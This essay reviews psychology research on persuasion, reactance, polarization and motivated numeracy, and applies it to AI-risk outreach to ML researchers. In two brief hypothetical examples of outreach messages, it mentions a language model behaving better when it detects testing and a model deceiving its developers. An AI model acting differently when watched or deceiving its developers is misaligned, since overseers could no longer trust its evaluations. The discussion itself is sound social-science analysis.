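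Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, ran five experiments with American participants. Each participant wrote a sentence about a political issue they cared deeply about. GPT-3, an early large language model, turned the sentence into a statement and wrote arguments about it. Participants rated the statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These opinions were settled. In Experiment 2, 76% of participants had held their position for more than four years, and 81% gave it exactly the same rating about a week later.

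The first two experiments resembled Taber and Lodge's. Participants read four short arguments for their position, four against it, or two of each, and wrote down their thoughts about each one. Velez and Liu told some participants to concentrate on whether the arguments were true. They told the others not to worry about accuracy and to think about how each argument fitted their existing beliefs, an instruction that should have made polarization more likely.

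Among the 1,782 people analysed in Experiment 1, attitude strength was practically the same whichever arguments they read. Certainty changed detectably only among people who read a mixture of arguments after being told to think about their existing beliefs, falling by about 1 point out of 100. In Experiment 2, with 1,137 people, attitude strength again did not change, and certainty fell slightly among those who read opposing arguments after being told to be accurate.

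These participants were biased against opposing arguments. In Experiment 1, those who saw only opposing arguments dismissed or disparaged about 25% of them, compared with 9% among those who saw only friendly ones. They also spent longer on the opposing arguments. In Experiment 2, participants rated arguments for their most important position about 2.7 points stronger than arguments against it, on a seven-point scale. The gap was only about half a point on an issue they cared less about. Taber and Lodge had proposed that biases like these polarize people by leaving them with more reasons for their view than against it, but Velez and Liu found the biases without the polarization.

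An ML researcher could likewise list six flaws in an outreach essay and become slightly less certain of their own view all the same.

The weakness of these two experiments is that most participants began at the top of the scale. Average certainty in Experiment 1 was already 97 out of 100, which left almost no room for it to rise.

### A civil rebuttal

In Experiment 3, Velez and Liu recruited 2,000 people and used longer, more forceful arguments. They had the model write some participants a "paragraph-long passionate rebuttal" of their position, while the rest read an unrelated text in the style of a news story. The rebuttals disagreed strongly but politely. One, addressed to a supporter of universal healthcare, agreed that healthcare should be a priority before objecting to the cost.

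The rebuttal lowered attitude strength by 0.51 points on the seven-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, but did not change certainty. Most people who read the unrelated text gave the maximum rating of 7, so the average had little room to rise and some strengthening could have gone undetected. Still, half a point is a large drop after a single paragraph, given that people had picked the opinion as one they cared deeply about.

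Taber and Lodge had found the most polarization among the politically knowledgeable, who know more facts they can argue with. But in Experiment 3, the rebuttal weakened attitudes by 0.43 points more in the most knowledgeable third of participants than in the least knowledgeable third. The result only just reached significance (*p* = 0.048) and came from an exploratory analysis of several characteristics, so it needs to be replicated. Still, it does not support the idea that knowing a subject well makes people react against arguments about it.

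### Belief challenges in Poland

Kossowska and colleagues studied similar resistance in Poland. *Facts Won't Save Us* (Kossowska and Knorr, 2026) summarises their experiments, in which participants read strong arguments against their own views on political subjects such as abortion and immigration and on some nonpolitical ones. A control group did an unrelated task instead, and its beliefs barely changed.

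Participants near the political centre changed their beliefs more than those towards the far left or far right. In every group, challenges weakened nonpolitical beliefs more than political ones. This is resistance to persuasion, not polarization, which would require participants to become more convinced after a challenge.

Kossowska and Knorr explain the resistance by identity. They argue that a political belief is part of how people see themselves and their groups, so a challenge to it feels like a threat. People at the political extremes may also have heard the counterarguments many times or thought harder about their replies, and the experiments do not rule this out. The pattern is not necessarily large elsewhere. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity‐of‐the‐right* reports two American studies with 6,181 participants in total, planned jointly by researchers who disagreed about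 the answer. People with more extreme politics tended to update less, but the association was very weak.

In *Neural correlates of belief change in political and non-political domains* (2026), Kossowska and colleagues scanned the brains of 43 people with firm left-wing views while they read counterarguments. Those who resisted most had more activity in a region that Kossowska and Knorr link to maintaining a sense of self. This fits their explanation that people resist to protect the self, but a correlation among 43 people cannot establish that cause.

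*Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, an earlier American experiment of the same kind, scanned 40 participants, but their answers are more useful than the scans. After they read the challenges, their belief in political statements fell by 0.31 points on average, compared with 1.28 for nonpolitical ones. Several weeks later, the 34 who answered again were still 0.20 points below their starting level on the political statements. The experiment had no unchallenged group, so part of the fall may be the usual drift of high first answers back towards the average. Even so, the political beliefs moved a little towards the counterarguments, with no sign of backfire.

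### An insulting rebuttal

For Experiment 4, Velez and Liu told the model to write an emotionally charged reply that "directly attacks what the person said". A participant who wanted free public universities read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to stop expecting handouts. Velez and Liu also replaced the outcome measures because so many people had given the highest possible answers. The new attitude defence scale measured how willing people were to defend their position in settings such as a public interview or a campus speech. The attitude extremity scale measured what consequences they would accept for it, up to losing a friend or going to jail.

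This time attitudes did polarize, though the effects were small. Among 2,017 participants, those who read the insulting reply scored 0.19 points higher on defence and 0.18 points higher on extremity, on seven-point scales, than those who read an unrelated text. The rise in defence was about a sixth of the difference in defence between the least and most politically knowledgeable people in the control group. The rise in extremity was a little over half of the difference in extremity between the same groups.

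Experiment 4 differed from Experiment 3 in both the tone of the arguments and the outcome scales, so the new scales might have produced the new result. In Experiment 5, Velez and Liu therefore assigned 1,922 people to an insulting reply, a civil one or an unrelated text, and measured everyone on the new scales.

| Change compared with an unrelated text | Insulting reply, Experiment 4 | Insulting reply, Experiment 5 | Civil reply, Experiment 5 |
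|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to defend the position | +0.19 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.22 |
| Willingness to bear costs for it | +0.18 | +0.20 | +0.09 (not significant) |

The insulting reply again made people more willing to bear costs for their position, but this time it did not make them more willing to defend it. Velez and Liu conclude that the vitriolic arguments were uniquely polarizing. The figures support a more cautious conclusion, because testing whether tone matters requires comparing the insulting reply with the civil one. On willingness to defend, the two differ by 0.20 points, or about 2.2 standard errors if the three groups were similar in size and spread. That difference is probably real, but it arises because the civil reply softened people's attitudes while the insulting one left them unchanged. On willingness to bear costs, where the insulting reply did harden attitudes,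 the two differ by only 0.11 points, or about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

The new scales also may not measure the same thing as the old ones. Someone who has just read an insult may say out of annoyance that they would go to jail for free tuition, without favouring it any more than before. Velez and Liu did not measure the effect of insults on the original strength and certainty scales, and they took their measurements soon after people read the message. However, the insults were mild by the standards of social media because OpenAI's content filters kept out derogatory terms, so real abuse might have a larger effect.

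Rudeness may have less effect on people's wider political views. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* describes a test in which about 3,300 British and American participants read counterarguments that varied in source, respectfulness and use of evidence. Participants were somewhat less polarized in their feelings about the main parties and their positions on ten general issues when the argument came from a supporter of their own party. The argument's respectfulness had no detectable effect on either measure. The study assessed views on the issue under discussion separately, so this result does not contradict Velez and Liu's.

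For outreach, this is modest evidence that civil arguments can soften even cherished opinions, and that insults fail to do so or make matters slightly worse. An advocate who tells a researcher that their work is reckless and that they do it for the money is closer to Experiment 4 than to Experiment 3. The same is true of researchers who ridicule advocates, since the results did not depend on which side was right. But the participants were all members of the public with opinions about politics. Few had professional knowledge of the issue they named, and no stranger was telling them that their own career might be dangerous.

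Velez and Liu suggest that people may meet aggression with aggression and hold their views more strongly as the quarrel escalates. They did not test this explanation against others, such as anger at being told what to think.

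## Reactance and the threat to freedom

Reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1966, describes how people respond when someone tries to take away a choice. It could explain hostility to AI risk outreach, because many advocates want researchers to change what they work on. But hostility counts as reactance only if the researcher believes they have a particular freedom, values it, and sees the message as a threat to it.

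### Brehm's theory

Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Tread on Me* that people count something as a freedom only if they know about it and feel able to exercise it. A programmer who never expected to choose their own projects does not feel a loss of freedom when a manager assigns one. Freedoms include opinions as well as actions. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* adds the freedom not to commit to any position, which a request to sign an open letter could threaten.

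A threat is anything that makes a freedom harder to exercise, and an attempt at persuasion can be a threat. Brehm expected reactance to be stronger when the freedom is more important to the person and when the threat is more severe.

Reactance is the urge to get the freedom back, and the most direct way to do so is to defy the message. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of American students who drank more after the minimum drinking age rose from 18 to 21. Reynolds-Tylus (2019) lists several indirect ways in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*. Someone who resents a message against binge drinking might come to like binge drinking more, spend time with people who do it, disparage whoever sent the message, or deny that binge drinking is much of a problem.

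Reactance could produce backfire in the strict sense through denial. A researcher told to abandon a project might restore their freedom by deciding that AI is less dangerous than they had thought.

A theory that allows so many responses can explain almost any bad reception after the fact. Brehm also believed that nobody could measure reactance directly, so researchers had to infer it from its supposed effects. Reynolds-Tylus complains that it became too common to blame reactance whenever a message failed. An advocate who attributes an angry reply to reactance is doing the same thing. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* describes two other motives for resisting, reluctance to change and concern about deception. A researcher who suspects that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise their products is concerned about deception, and may not feel that anyone is restricting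 their choices.

### Measuring anger and negative thoughts

The communication researchers Dillard and Shen challenged Brehm's view in 2005 with two experiments, one on flossing and one on student drinking, each using more and less threatening versions of a message. They compared four accounts of reactance: negative thoughts alone, anger alone, both as separate processes, or both as inseparable parts of one reaction. The last account fitted their data best, and most later researchers have adopted it.

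Dillard and Shen measured anger by asking people to rate, from 0 to 4, how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message had made them. They measured negative thoughts by asking people to write down whatever had been in their minds while reading. Assistants divided these notes into single thoughts, removed expressions of feeling and anything irrelevant to the message, and counted the negative thoughts that remained. Many later researchers have saved time by asking people directly how negative their thoughts were.

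People can dislike a message for reasons unrelated to freedom, and Reynolds-Tylus mentions bad grammar and a poor choice of font. Researchers therefore also ask whether people saw a threat, with statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me". The result is a two-step model, in which people first perceive a threat and then feel reactance:

forceful wording → perceived threat to freedom → reactance → weaker persuasion

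*Pushing Reactance Theory* (2025) reports a web experiment with 955 people on requests for advice. The proposed reactance process fitted the data better than theoretical alternatives.

*Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025) puts numbers on every link. In April 2021, 190 Americans who had not completed a course of COVID-19 vaccination read a short post that appeared to come from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Some posts began "Please choose to get a COVID-19 vaccine" and others "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine". The forceful wording raised perceived threat by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of threat went with 0.47 units more reactance, and each unit of reactance went with an attitude to the vaccine that was 0.54 points less favourable. Multiplying the three gives the effect of the wording through this route:

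0.94 × 0.47 × (−0.54) ≈ −0.24 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.48 to −0.08. Since the standard deviation of the attitude scores was 1.41 points, the loss is about 0.17 standard deviations.

### How much forceful wording costs

The meta-analysis *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants. Its findings generally agreed with the theory, although results differed considerably from study to study. A second meta-analysis, *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), found that reactance was consistently but relatively weakly associated with lower persuasion. Adding more forceful features to a message did not predict a stronger reaction.

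*Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2025) covered 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024. It expressed each link as a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one perfectly predicts the other.

| Link | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Forceful wording and anger | .21 |
| Forceful wording and negative thoughts | .17 |
| Forceful wording and reactance | .20 |
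| Anger and persuasion | −.23 |
| Negative thoughts and persuasion | −.18 |

These figures give a rough estimate of how much forceful wording reduces persuasion. The effect through anger is .21 × (−.23) ≈ −.048, and the effect through negative thoughts is .17 × (−.18) ≈ −.031. If the two routes are separate, they add up to about −.08. If anger and negative thoughts are parts of one reaction, as Dillard and Shen concluded, adding them counts much of the same effect twice, and it is better to multiply .20 by a figure midway between −.23 and −.18, which gives about −.04.

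For two groups of equal size, the difference between them in standard deviations is about twice the correlation, when the correlation is small. This implies that forceful wording reduces persuasion by between 0.08 and 0.16 standard deviations. If the same figures applied to researchers' estimates of AI risk, where Kauk found a standard deviation of 23 points, the estimates would be about 2 to 4 percentage points lower after a forceful message than after a milder one. Detecting a difference that small would take between 625 and 2,500 researchers per group.

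The calculation assumes that wording affects persuasion only through reactance. Forceful messages are often clearer, which could make them more persuasive, but they could also make the writer seem less credible.

It also assumes that reactance causes the loss of persuasion, but experimenters randomly assign only the wording, not the anger. People who already opposed vaccination, for instance, may be both angrier about a vaccine message and harder to persuade. Some of the −.23 would then reflect their earlier opinions, and forceful wording would reduce persuasion less than it appears to. Random error in people's answers has the opposite effect, because it usually makes correlations look weaker than they are. The averages also come from partly different sets of studies, so their product may not match the typical result within a single study.

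Even if all the assumptions hold, the estimate compares a forceful message with a gentle one rather than with no message. If a gentle essay would raise a reader's rating of the risk by 5 points and forceful wording reduces that gain by 3, the forceful essay still raises the rating by 2. The same limit applies to a 1991 experiment that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, in which forceful messages against alcohol increased students' drinking more than gentle ones did.

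Some studies of climate change communication had suggested that messages about the scientific consensus provoke reactance in conservatives. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) pooled 20 experiments, with 19,200 participants, that compared such messages with a control condition without them. On average, the messages had a small positive effect on attitudes to climate change. Any reactance was not enough to cancel the benefit overall, although the result could have been worse among some conservatives.

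Li and Shi found almost no difference in reactance (*r* = −.02) between messages that describe the benefits of following advice and messages that describe the harms of ignoring it. *Ditch the directives*, Hong Kong Baptist University's summary of their research, concludes that tone matters far more than framing. This is mildly reassuring for advocates who might worry that talk of catastrophe provokes reactance whatever the tone, but the comparison of anger used only six results. A typical message about harms also warns of something far less serious than human extinction, such as unattractive skin from neglecting sunscreen.

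### When disagreement counts as reactance

A more basic problem is that the usual scales don't fully separate reactance from disagreement. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, measured reactance partly with the statement "The thoughts I had while watching this video were mostly unfavorable." Anyone who thought the video was wrong would agree with that, even if they felt no pressure.

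The trial's reactance score is the average of four anger items and three items about negative thoughts, so two ML researchers who read an outreach essay could get the same score for different reasons. On a scale from 1 to 7, one who finds a mistake in the argument but is hardly annoyed might give 2 for each anger item and 7 for each item about negative thoughts. Another who has no particular objection but resents the lecture might give 5 for each anger item and 3 for each item about negative thoughts. Both score 29/7, or about 4.1, and an experimenter who looked only at the scores would conclude that they were equally reactant.

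This problem is likely to be worse with experts. A student who reads that a language model might deceive its developers may have little to say about the evidence, while a researcher who trains such models can point to an unsuitable baseline, an unrealistic prompt and papers with different results. If the experimenter counts negative thoughts as reactance, this knowledge raises the researcher's score. The score will also predict who remains unpersuaded, since finding flaws in an argument is a reason not to accept it.

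*Two Sides of the Same Quip* provides direct evidence that the scale picks up other things. Some of the vaccine posts joked that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit as a child need not worry about what is in the vaccine. Apart from any effect that depended on how funny people found it, the joke raised reactance scores by 0.33 units, and this increase did not come from a greater sense of threat. Perhaps the joke made a public health agency look flippant. *Two Sides of the Same Quip* accepts that the combined measure partly captures resistance unrelated to freedom.

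Asking readers about perceived threat helps, but their answers can also reflect disagreement with the message. A reader who thinks an essay is misleading may well agree with one of the standard statements, "The message tried to manipulate me". *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) reports two experiments with environmental appeals in which conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by every version. They may have felt that they had more freedom to lose, or they may simply have disagreed with the appeals.

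A better safeguard is to give everyone the same argument and randomly vary how forceful the wording is. Flaws in the argument cannot then explain why one group has more negative thoughts than the other. But the forceful versions often change the argument too. Phrases in these experiments include "it is impossible to deny" and "Stop the denial!", and *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* objects that organ donation campaigns would be unlikely to use such authoritative language. An ML researcher who reads that catastrophic risk is impossible to deny may be irritated because the statement is false, given how many of their colleagues deny it. To isolate reactance, an experimenter would have to make the recommendation more forceful without stating the claims behind it with more certainty.

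### Ways to soften a message

Advocates can try to prevent reactance by reminding people that they have a choice, for example by adding "but you are free to accept or refuse" to a request. Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, pooled 52 experiments with 19,528 participants and found that the phrase increased compliance by 0.44 standard deviations on average. However, the evidence is poor. Only seven experiments had a low risk of bias, and their average effect was 0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. Another check suggested that only about 6% of experiments like these would produce a significant result, when 5% would do so by chance alone.

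Telling people they are free to refuse might not help much with outreach, even if it reliably makes them more likely to comply. The technique is for requests like asking a stranger for bus fare, where the person only has to say yes. Outreach tries to convince researchers that AI is dangerous, and being free to refuse gives them no reason to believe that.

Restoration postscripts apply the same idea by ending a persuasive message with words such as "The choice is yours. You are free to decide for yourself." Reynolds-Tylus reports mixed results. A postscript made students feel less threatened by a message about exercise. In an experiment on recycling, it helped only when the message was forceful, and in radio advertisements for organ donation it made no difference. The radio postscript had fewer than ten words and the others more than fifty, so it may have been too short to notice. Rosenberg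 and colleagues warn that a postscript can be counterproductive after a gentle message. Perhaps it draws attention to pressure the reader had not felt. An advocate who has written "you must" would probably do better to delete it than to add a postscript.

Offering a real choice between actions looks more promising, though the evidence comes from only a few studies. In one experiment, students felt less threatened by advice to wear sunscreen or protective clothing than by advice that mentioned only sunscreen. In another, people given five ways to save energy or water felt less threatened if they could choose among them than if they had to do all five. An advocate could likewise let a researcher choose between adding a safety test to their next paper and reviewing someone else's, instead of asking them to change careers.

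Giving reasons may also help. *Don't touch that dial* describes an experiment on changes to smart thermostat settings, in which people reported less anger and fewer negative thoughts when they received a transparent justification for the change. The evidence that they also felt less threatened was weaker, so the justification may have worked mainly by making the change seem sensible.

Including the other side of the argument has a drawback. *Responses to position-disconfirming meta-advice* (2026) reports an experiment with Americans who were either for or against advising others to get vaccinated. Advice that contradicted their position caused less reactance when it was paired with advice that supported their position. But the pairing also weakened their impression that others approved of the contrary position, which made them less receptive to that position. An essay that gives equal space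 to sceptics of AI risk might similarly seem less pushy but suggest that fewer researchers are worried.

The choice of messenger could also matter. Rosenberg and colleagues say that people are more likely to feel threatened by experts and authorities, and less likely to by people similar to themselves. An ML researcher's colleague is both an expert and a peer, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

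### Three messages to a researcher

Whether reactance applies to outreach depends on what the advocate says. An academic who studies how to make language models more capable might receive one of three messages.

The first is the factual claim that a certain model behaves better when it detects that someone is testing it. The academic may doubt the result or be embarrassed by it, but it doesn't stop them from doing anything. Brehm's freedoms include opinions, so a claim becomes a plausible threat when it comes with pressure to agree, as in "no serious researcher can doubt this". If every claim counted as a threat to the freedom to believe the opposite, the theory would predict reactance to any textbook.

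The second message is a forecast that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction. It contains no instruction either, but the academic may guess that something like a limit on model size or disapproval from colleagues will follow, and whether they feel threatened depends on that guess. Someone who proves theorems about small networks has little reason to expect restrictions, while someone who needs a large computing budget has more. If both respond with equal hostility, reactance is not a very good explanation, and they may instead both think that the 10% has no basis.

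The third message, which tells the academic to stop their current research and work on safety instead, meets all of Brehm's conditions. Academics know that they can choose their topics, have done so for years, and often accept lower pay to keep that freedom. Reactance theory predicts that the academic will become more attached to the topic, think less of the advocate, and perhaps play down the danger. It predicts less reactance from an engineer whose employer decides what they work on, even though the engineer may have more money at stake.

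Advocates often send the second and third messages together, which makes it hard to know what the recipient is objecting to. An experimenter could separate them by sending every researcher the same forecast and adding the demand for a randomly chosen half. If the researchers who received the demand felt more threatened and gave lower estimates of the risk, the quality of the forecast could not explain the difference. The experimenter would still have to check whether the demand had simply made the advocate look less trustworthy.

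### A compulsory statement

In 2020, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest ML conferences, made a milder demand of the whole field by requiring every paper to include a statement of its "broader impact", covering possible harms to society as well as benefits. The requirement was about ethics in general, not extinction, but ML researchers had to do something that many had never done.

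*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three quarters of whom had submitted papers. Among the respondents, 56% said broader impact was the wrong way to frame the requirement and 44% said it was the right way. Some comments sound like reactance. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others called the requirement a "bureaucratic constraint" or "one more burden that falls on the shoulders of already overworked researchers".

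These complaints, though, are mostly about pointless work, not about losing a choice. More than 75% of those who had submitted papers believed the statements had not counted at all in the decisions. Some respondents felt unqualified to write one, and some theorists thought their work was so far from any application that they could only speculate. When asked what would have helped most, 92% wanted examples of statements, and guidelines were the next most popular request. People who resent an instruction do not usually ask for more detailed instructions. One supporter praised the requirement because it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research".

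Abuhamad and Rheault report no measure of anger or perceived threat, and their respondents chose to answer a survey that circulated online, so the percentages may not represent the field. Authors' behavior is easier to establish. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) examined the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The conference had told authors of very theoretical or general work that they were "free to" write that a discussion was not applicable, which comes close to the "but you are free" technique. Authors opted out in only 10% of papers overall and 25% of theory papers, although doing so was an easy way for annoyed authors to restore their freedom. However, some may have decided against opting out because they worried about what reviewers would think, and the figures exclude rejected papers and any that authors chose not to submit.

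Authors could also resist by complying as little as possible. Half of the statements had 138 words or fewer. *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), a blog post by a researcher who had helped study them, describes many as "fairly vacuous", with words like "privacy" and "fairness" but little engagement with existing research. This could be reactance, but it is also what one would expect from busy people who think nobody will read the result. Most authors in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey had spent less than two hours on the task.

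NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year and introduced a checklist. According to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022), the conference now encouraged authors to discuss negative impacts but did not require a statement. The organisers explained that authors wanted more flexibility and more guidance, but reactance theory would predict only the desire for flexibility.

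## Identity-protective cognition and the dispute over motivated numeracy

People show reactance when they face a demand or suspect one is coming, so it does little to explain why a researcher might dismiss a bare factual claim about AI risk. Identity-protective cognition could explain it, because agreeing with a fact can sometimes lower a person's standing in a group. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues have also argued that people who reason well are especially prone to identity-protective cognition. If so, ML researchers could be among the hardest people to persuade. The best-known evidence that good reasoners are more prone to it is a single experiment, and other researchers have often failed to reproduce its central result.

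### How a fact becomes a badge

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) starts from factual questions on which rival groups have taken opposite sides, so that a person's answer signals which group they belong to. One example in the United States is whether human activity is warming the planet. On questions that don't signal group membership, such as whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, people of all kinds mostly accept the best evidence. Kahan and colleagues stress that very few factual questions ever come to signal group membership.

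When a belief about a fact signals membership in a group, being wrong about it does an ordinary person almost no harm. One voter's opinion on climate change affects neither the climate nor the law, but a voter who disagrees with friends and colleagues can lose their trust and perhaps a job. Where the group's view and the truth differ, the individual is better off with the group's view, even though everyone suffers if a whole society reasons this way.

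In Kahan's account, people unconsciously judge evidence by whether it suits their group. Finding plausible reasons for the group's position in a difficult set of data takes ability. People with more ability should therefore defend that position more successfully, and opposing groups should disagree most among their most able members.

The groups can be defined by values as well as by political party. Kahan's wider research programme, cultural cognition, sorts people by how far they favour hierarchy over equality and how far they favour individual freedom over obligations to the community. In American disputes about environmental and technological risks, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians tend to take opposite sides.

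Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, describes an experiment on how a fact becomes a sign of group identity. Americans who read neutral information about the Zika virus did not divide along cultural lines. When the information linked Zika to global warming, cultural groups had opposing emotional reactions, and when it linked Zika to unlawful immigration, those reactions reversed. An advocate who ties AI risk to a political cause could create a similar division without changing the evidence. However, the experiment concerned feelings about the virus, and people can dislike how someone presents a risk without misjudging its size.

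### Why it is neither backfire nor reactance

People who protect their identity may still move towards the evidence, only less far than they should. A standard rule for changing one's mind is

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and reads about an experiment whose strength is 3. Their estimate should rise to about 5.8%. If they treat the strength as 1.2, because their colleagues would laugh at the conclusion, it rises to only 2.4%. If they ignore the experiment, which means treating its strength as 1, it stays at 2%. Backfire occurs only if they treat the strength as less than 1, so that evidence of danger lowers their estimate.

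Another difference is that reactance should depend on how pushy the message is, whereas identity-protective cognition should depend on which conclusion a person's group favours. A finding that would make an academic look like a doomsayer to their laboratory can trigger identity-protective cognition even if the message demands nothing of them.

### Skin cream and gun control

In spring 2013, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a problem about interpreting data. They also used a set of word problems to measure each person's numeracy, meaning the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. On average, people got 3.7 of these right, and the top tenth got between seven and nine right.

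Some participants saw the figures below, without the last column. They had to say whether crime was more likely to fall, or more likely to rise, in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns than in cities without a ban.

| | Crime went up | Crime went down | Share of cities where crime went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75 ÷ 298 ≈ 25% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 21 ÷ 128 ≈ 16% |

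Cities with a ban were more likely to see a decrease in crime: it fell in 25% of them and in 16% of the others. People can wrongly conclude that the ban went with more crime if they compare counts instead of proportions. Among cities with a ban, crime went up in 223 and down in only 75, but that comparison ignores the cities without one. Comparing the 223 with the 107 cities without a ban where crime went up is also misleading, because there were more than twice as many cities with a ban. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* (2024) attributes such mistakes partly to practice, since people compare whole numbers all the time and fractions much less often.

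Kahan and colleagues made three more versions from the same four numbers. In one, they swapped the column headings, which reversed the right answer, so that the ban was associated with more crime. In the other two, the numbers described patients whose rash got better or worse with or without a new skin cream, a subject on which neither party has a position.

Across all versions of the problem, 59% of people chose the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing. In the skin cream version, 75% of the most numerate tenth were right, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well. In the gun control version, only 57% of the most numerate tenth were right.

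Politics made a large difference to the gun control answers. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare partisans whose side the data supported with partisans whose side the data contradicted. Among people who scored three on the numeracy test, the first group was 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly. Among those who scored seven, the gap was 45 points. The table shows where the extra 20 points came from. Each figure is the estimated advantage of someone who scored seven over someone with the same politics who scored three, with its 95% margin of error.

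| What the data showed | Liberal Democrats | Conservative Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The ban went with less crime | +32 points (±20) | +3 points (±16) |
| The ban went with more crime | +11 points (±20) | +21 points (±16) |

Numeracy clearly helped only when the right answer was the one a person's party would like. Kahan and colleagues think this happened because people check a result only if it looks unwelcome. The wrong answer looks right at first glance, so people accept it if it suits their politics. Otherwise they look again, and the more numerate find the mistake. Less numerate partisans often missed the right answer even when it suited them, so they were not simply choosing the answer their party would like.

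The gun control and skin cream problems differ in more than politics. In the skin cream problem, experimenters divided the patients into two groups, but in the gun control problem, cities chose their own policies. A good statistician would know that cities with different policies may also differ in many other ways, and might take the question less seriously. That could help explain why the most numerate did worse on the gun control problem, although it doesn't explain why the two parties went wrong on different versions of it.

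The crucial estimate is also imprecise. The gap grew by 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true growth could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36 points. Even if it were 20, another experiment of the same size and design would have only about a 70% chance of detecting it. If it were 10, the chance would be about 23%. One failed replication would therefore be weak evidence against the effect, but repeated failures in large samples would be strong evidence.

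### An argument about fair replication

The experiment supports two claims. The first is that people interpret data more accurately when the right answer suits their politics. The second, which Kahan and colleagues call motivated numeracy, is that this bias is larger among people who are good with numbers. Several later studies found the bias but did not find that it was larger among these people.

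In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) gave 76 Brown University undergraduates several problems each. Their main analysis covered the 55 students who had seen at least one neutral problem, one with a politically welcome answer and one with an unwelcome answer. These students showed the political bias, but it was no larger among the more numerate (*p* = 0.94). They wrote in the abstract that they had "failed to replicate" the motivated numeracy effect.

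Kahan objected by email that the sample was too small and too uniform in politics and numeracy to test his result. *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reproduces the exchange. Sloman at first agreed that "we didn't fail to replicate any specific study of yours". When Kahan asked for a correction, Sloman replied that the study was still a conceptual replication, a test of the same idea by somewhat different methods. He also pointed out that each student had solved more problems than Kahan's participants had. Gelman sided with Kahan and suggested that the study might have been too noisy to show much either way.

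Kahan and Peters then published a reply. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's summary, they argued that researchers should not report a "nonreplication" unless they have faithfully recreated the original study with high statistical power. They also reported a successful replication of their own.

In a guest post on Kahan's website, the psychologist Mark Brandt says a convincing replication needs independent, rigorous researchers who define the effect they are looking for, follow the original methods as exactly as possible, test enough people, publish all the details and compare the two sets of results critically. He concludes that Ballarini and Sloman's study reveals little about motivated numeracy. Giving each student more problems measures that student's bias more precisely but does not increase the number of students being compared.

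Another serious weakness was that only 1% of the students called themselves conservative, so nearly all of them would have welcomed the same answer. If students found it easier to believe that gun control reduces crime for a reason unrelated to their politics, the study could not have detected this.

Kahan was right about this study, and Ballarini and Sloman acknowledge in their paper that their sample may have been too small. Another part of their experiment is more relevant to outreach. Before answering, some of the students had to choose among written interpretations of the data, one of which compared the ratios correctly. Among the more numerate students, the gap between welcome and unwelcome problems was 25 points without these interpretations and 3 points with them. Skilled people may therefore recognise good reasoning that goes against their politics when someone shows it to them,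 although the groups were again very small.

### Larger tests

Two later studies with more varied participants are harder to dismiss. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, adapted the experiment to immigration. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with a nationally representative sample in the United States. The table also includes three earlier experiments. For two of them, Kahan and Peters's own replication and an Australian experiment by Nurse and Grant, it relies on Connor and colleagues' account.

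| Experiment | Participants | Subject | Was political bias larger among the numerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 Americans | Gun control | Yes |
| Kahan and Peters | 1,596 Americans | Gun control | Yes |
| Nurse and Grant | 504 Australians | Climate change | Yes |
| Connor and colleagues | 746 people, mostly British | Immigration | No |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 Americans | Five political issues | No |

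Connor and colleagues told participants that the table showed whether a stricter entry policy had increased or reduced radicalisation among immigrants. Participants did better when the right answer fitted their cultural values (*p* = 0.03 on one of Kahan's two scales and 0.04 on the other). Numeracy had no detectable effect on this bias. Connor and colleagues still write that they "reproduce the motivated numeracy effect", because they use the term for the bias itself. A reader who saw only that phrase would think the study supported Kahan, although its result on numeracy went against him.

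This study was not decisive either. Connor and colleagues had planned for 1,600 participants but could not afford that many. They also asked everyone to spend ten minutes researching the subject online beforehand, which Kahan's participants had not done. The numeracy test was also easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, so it could not distinguish people who were good with numbers from those who were very good.

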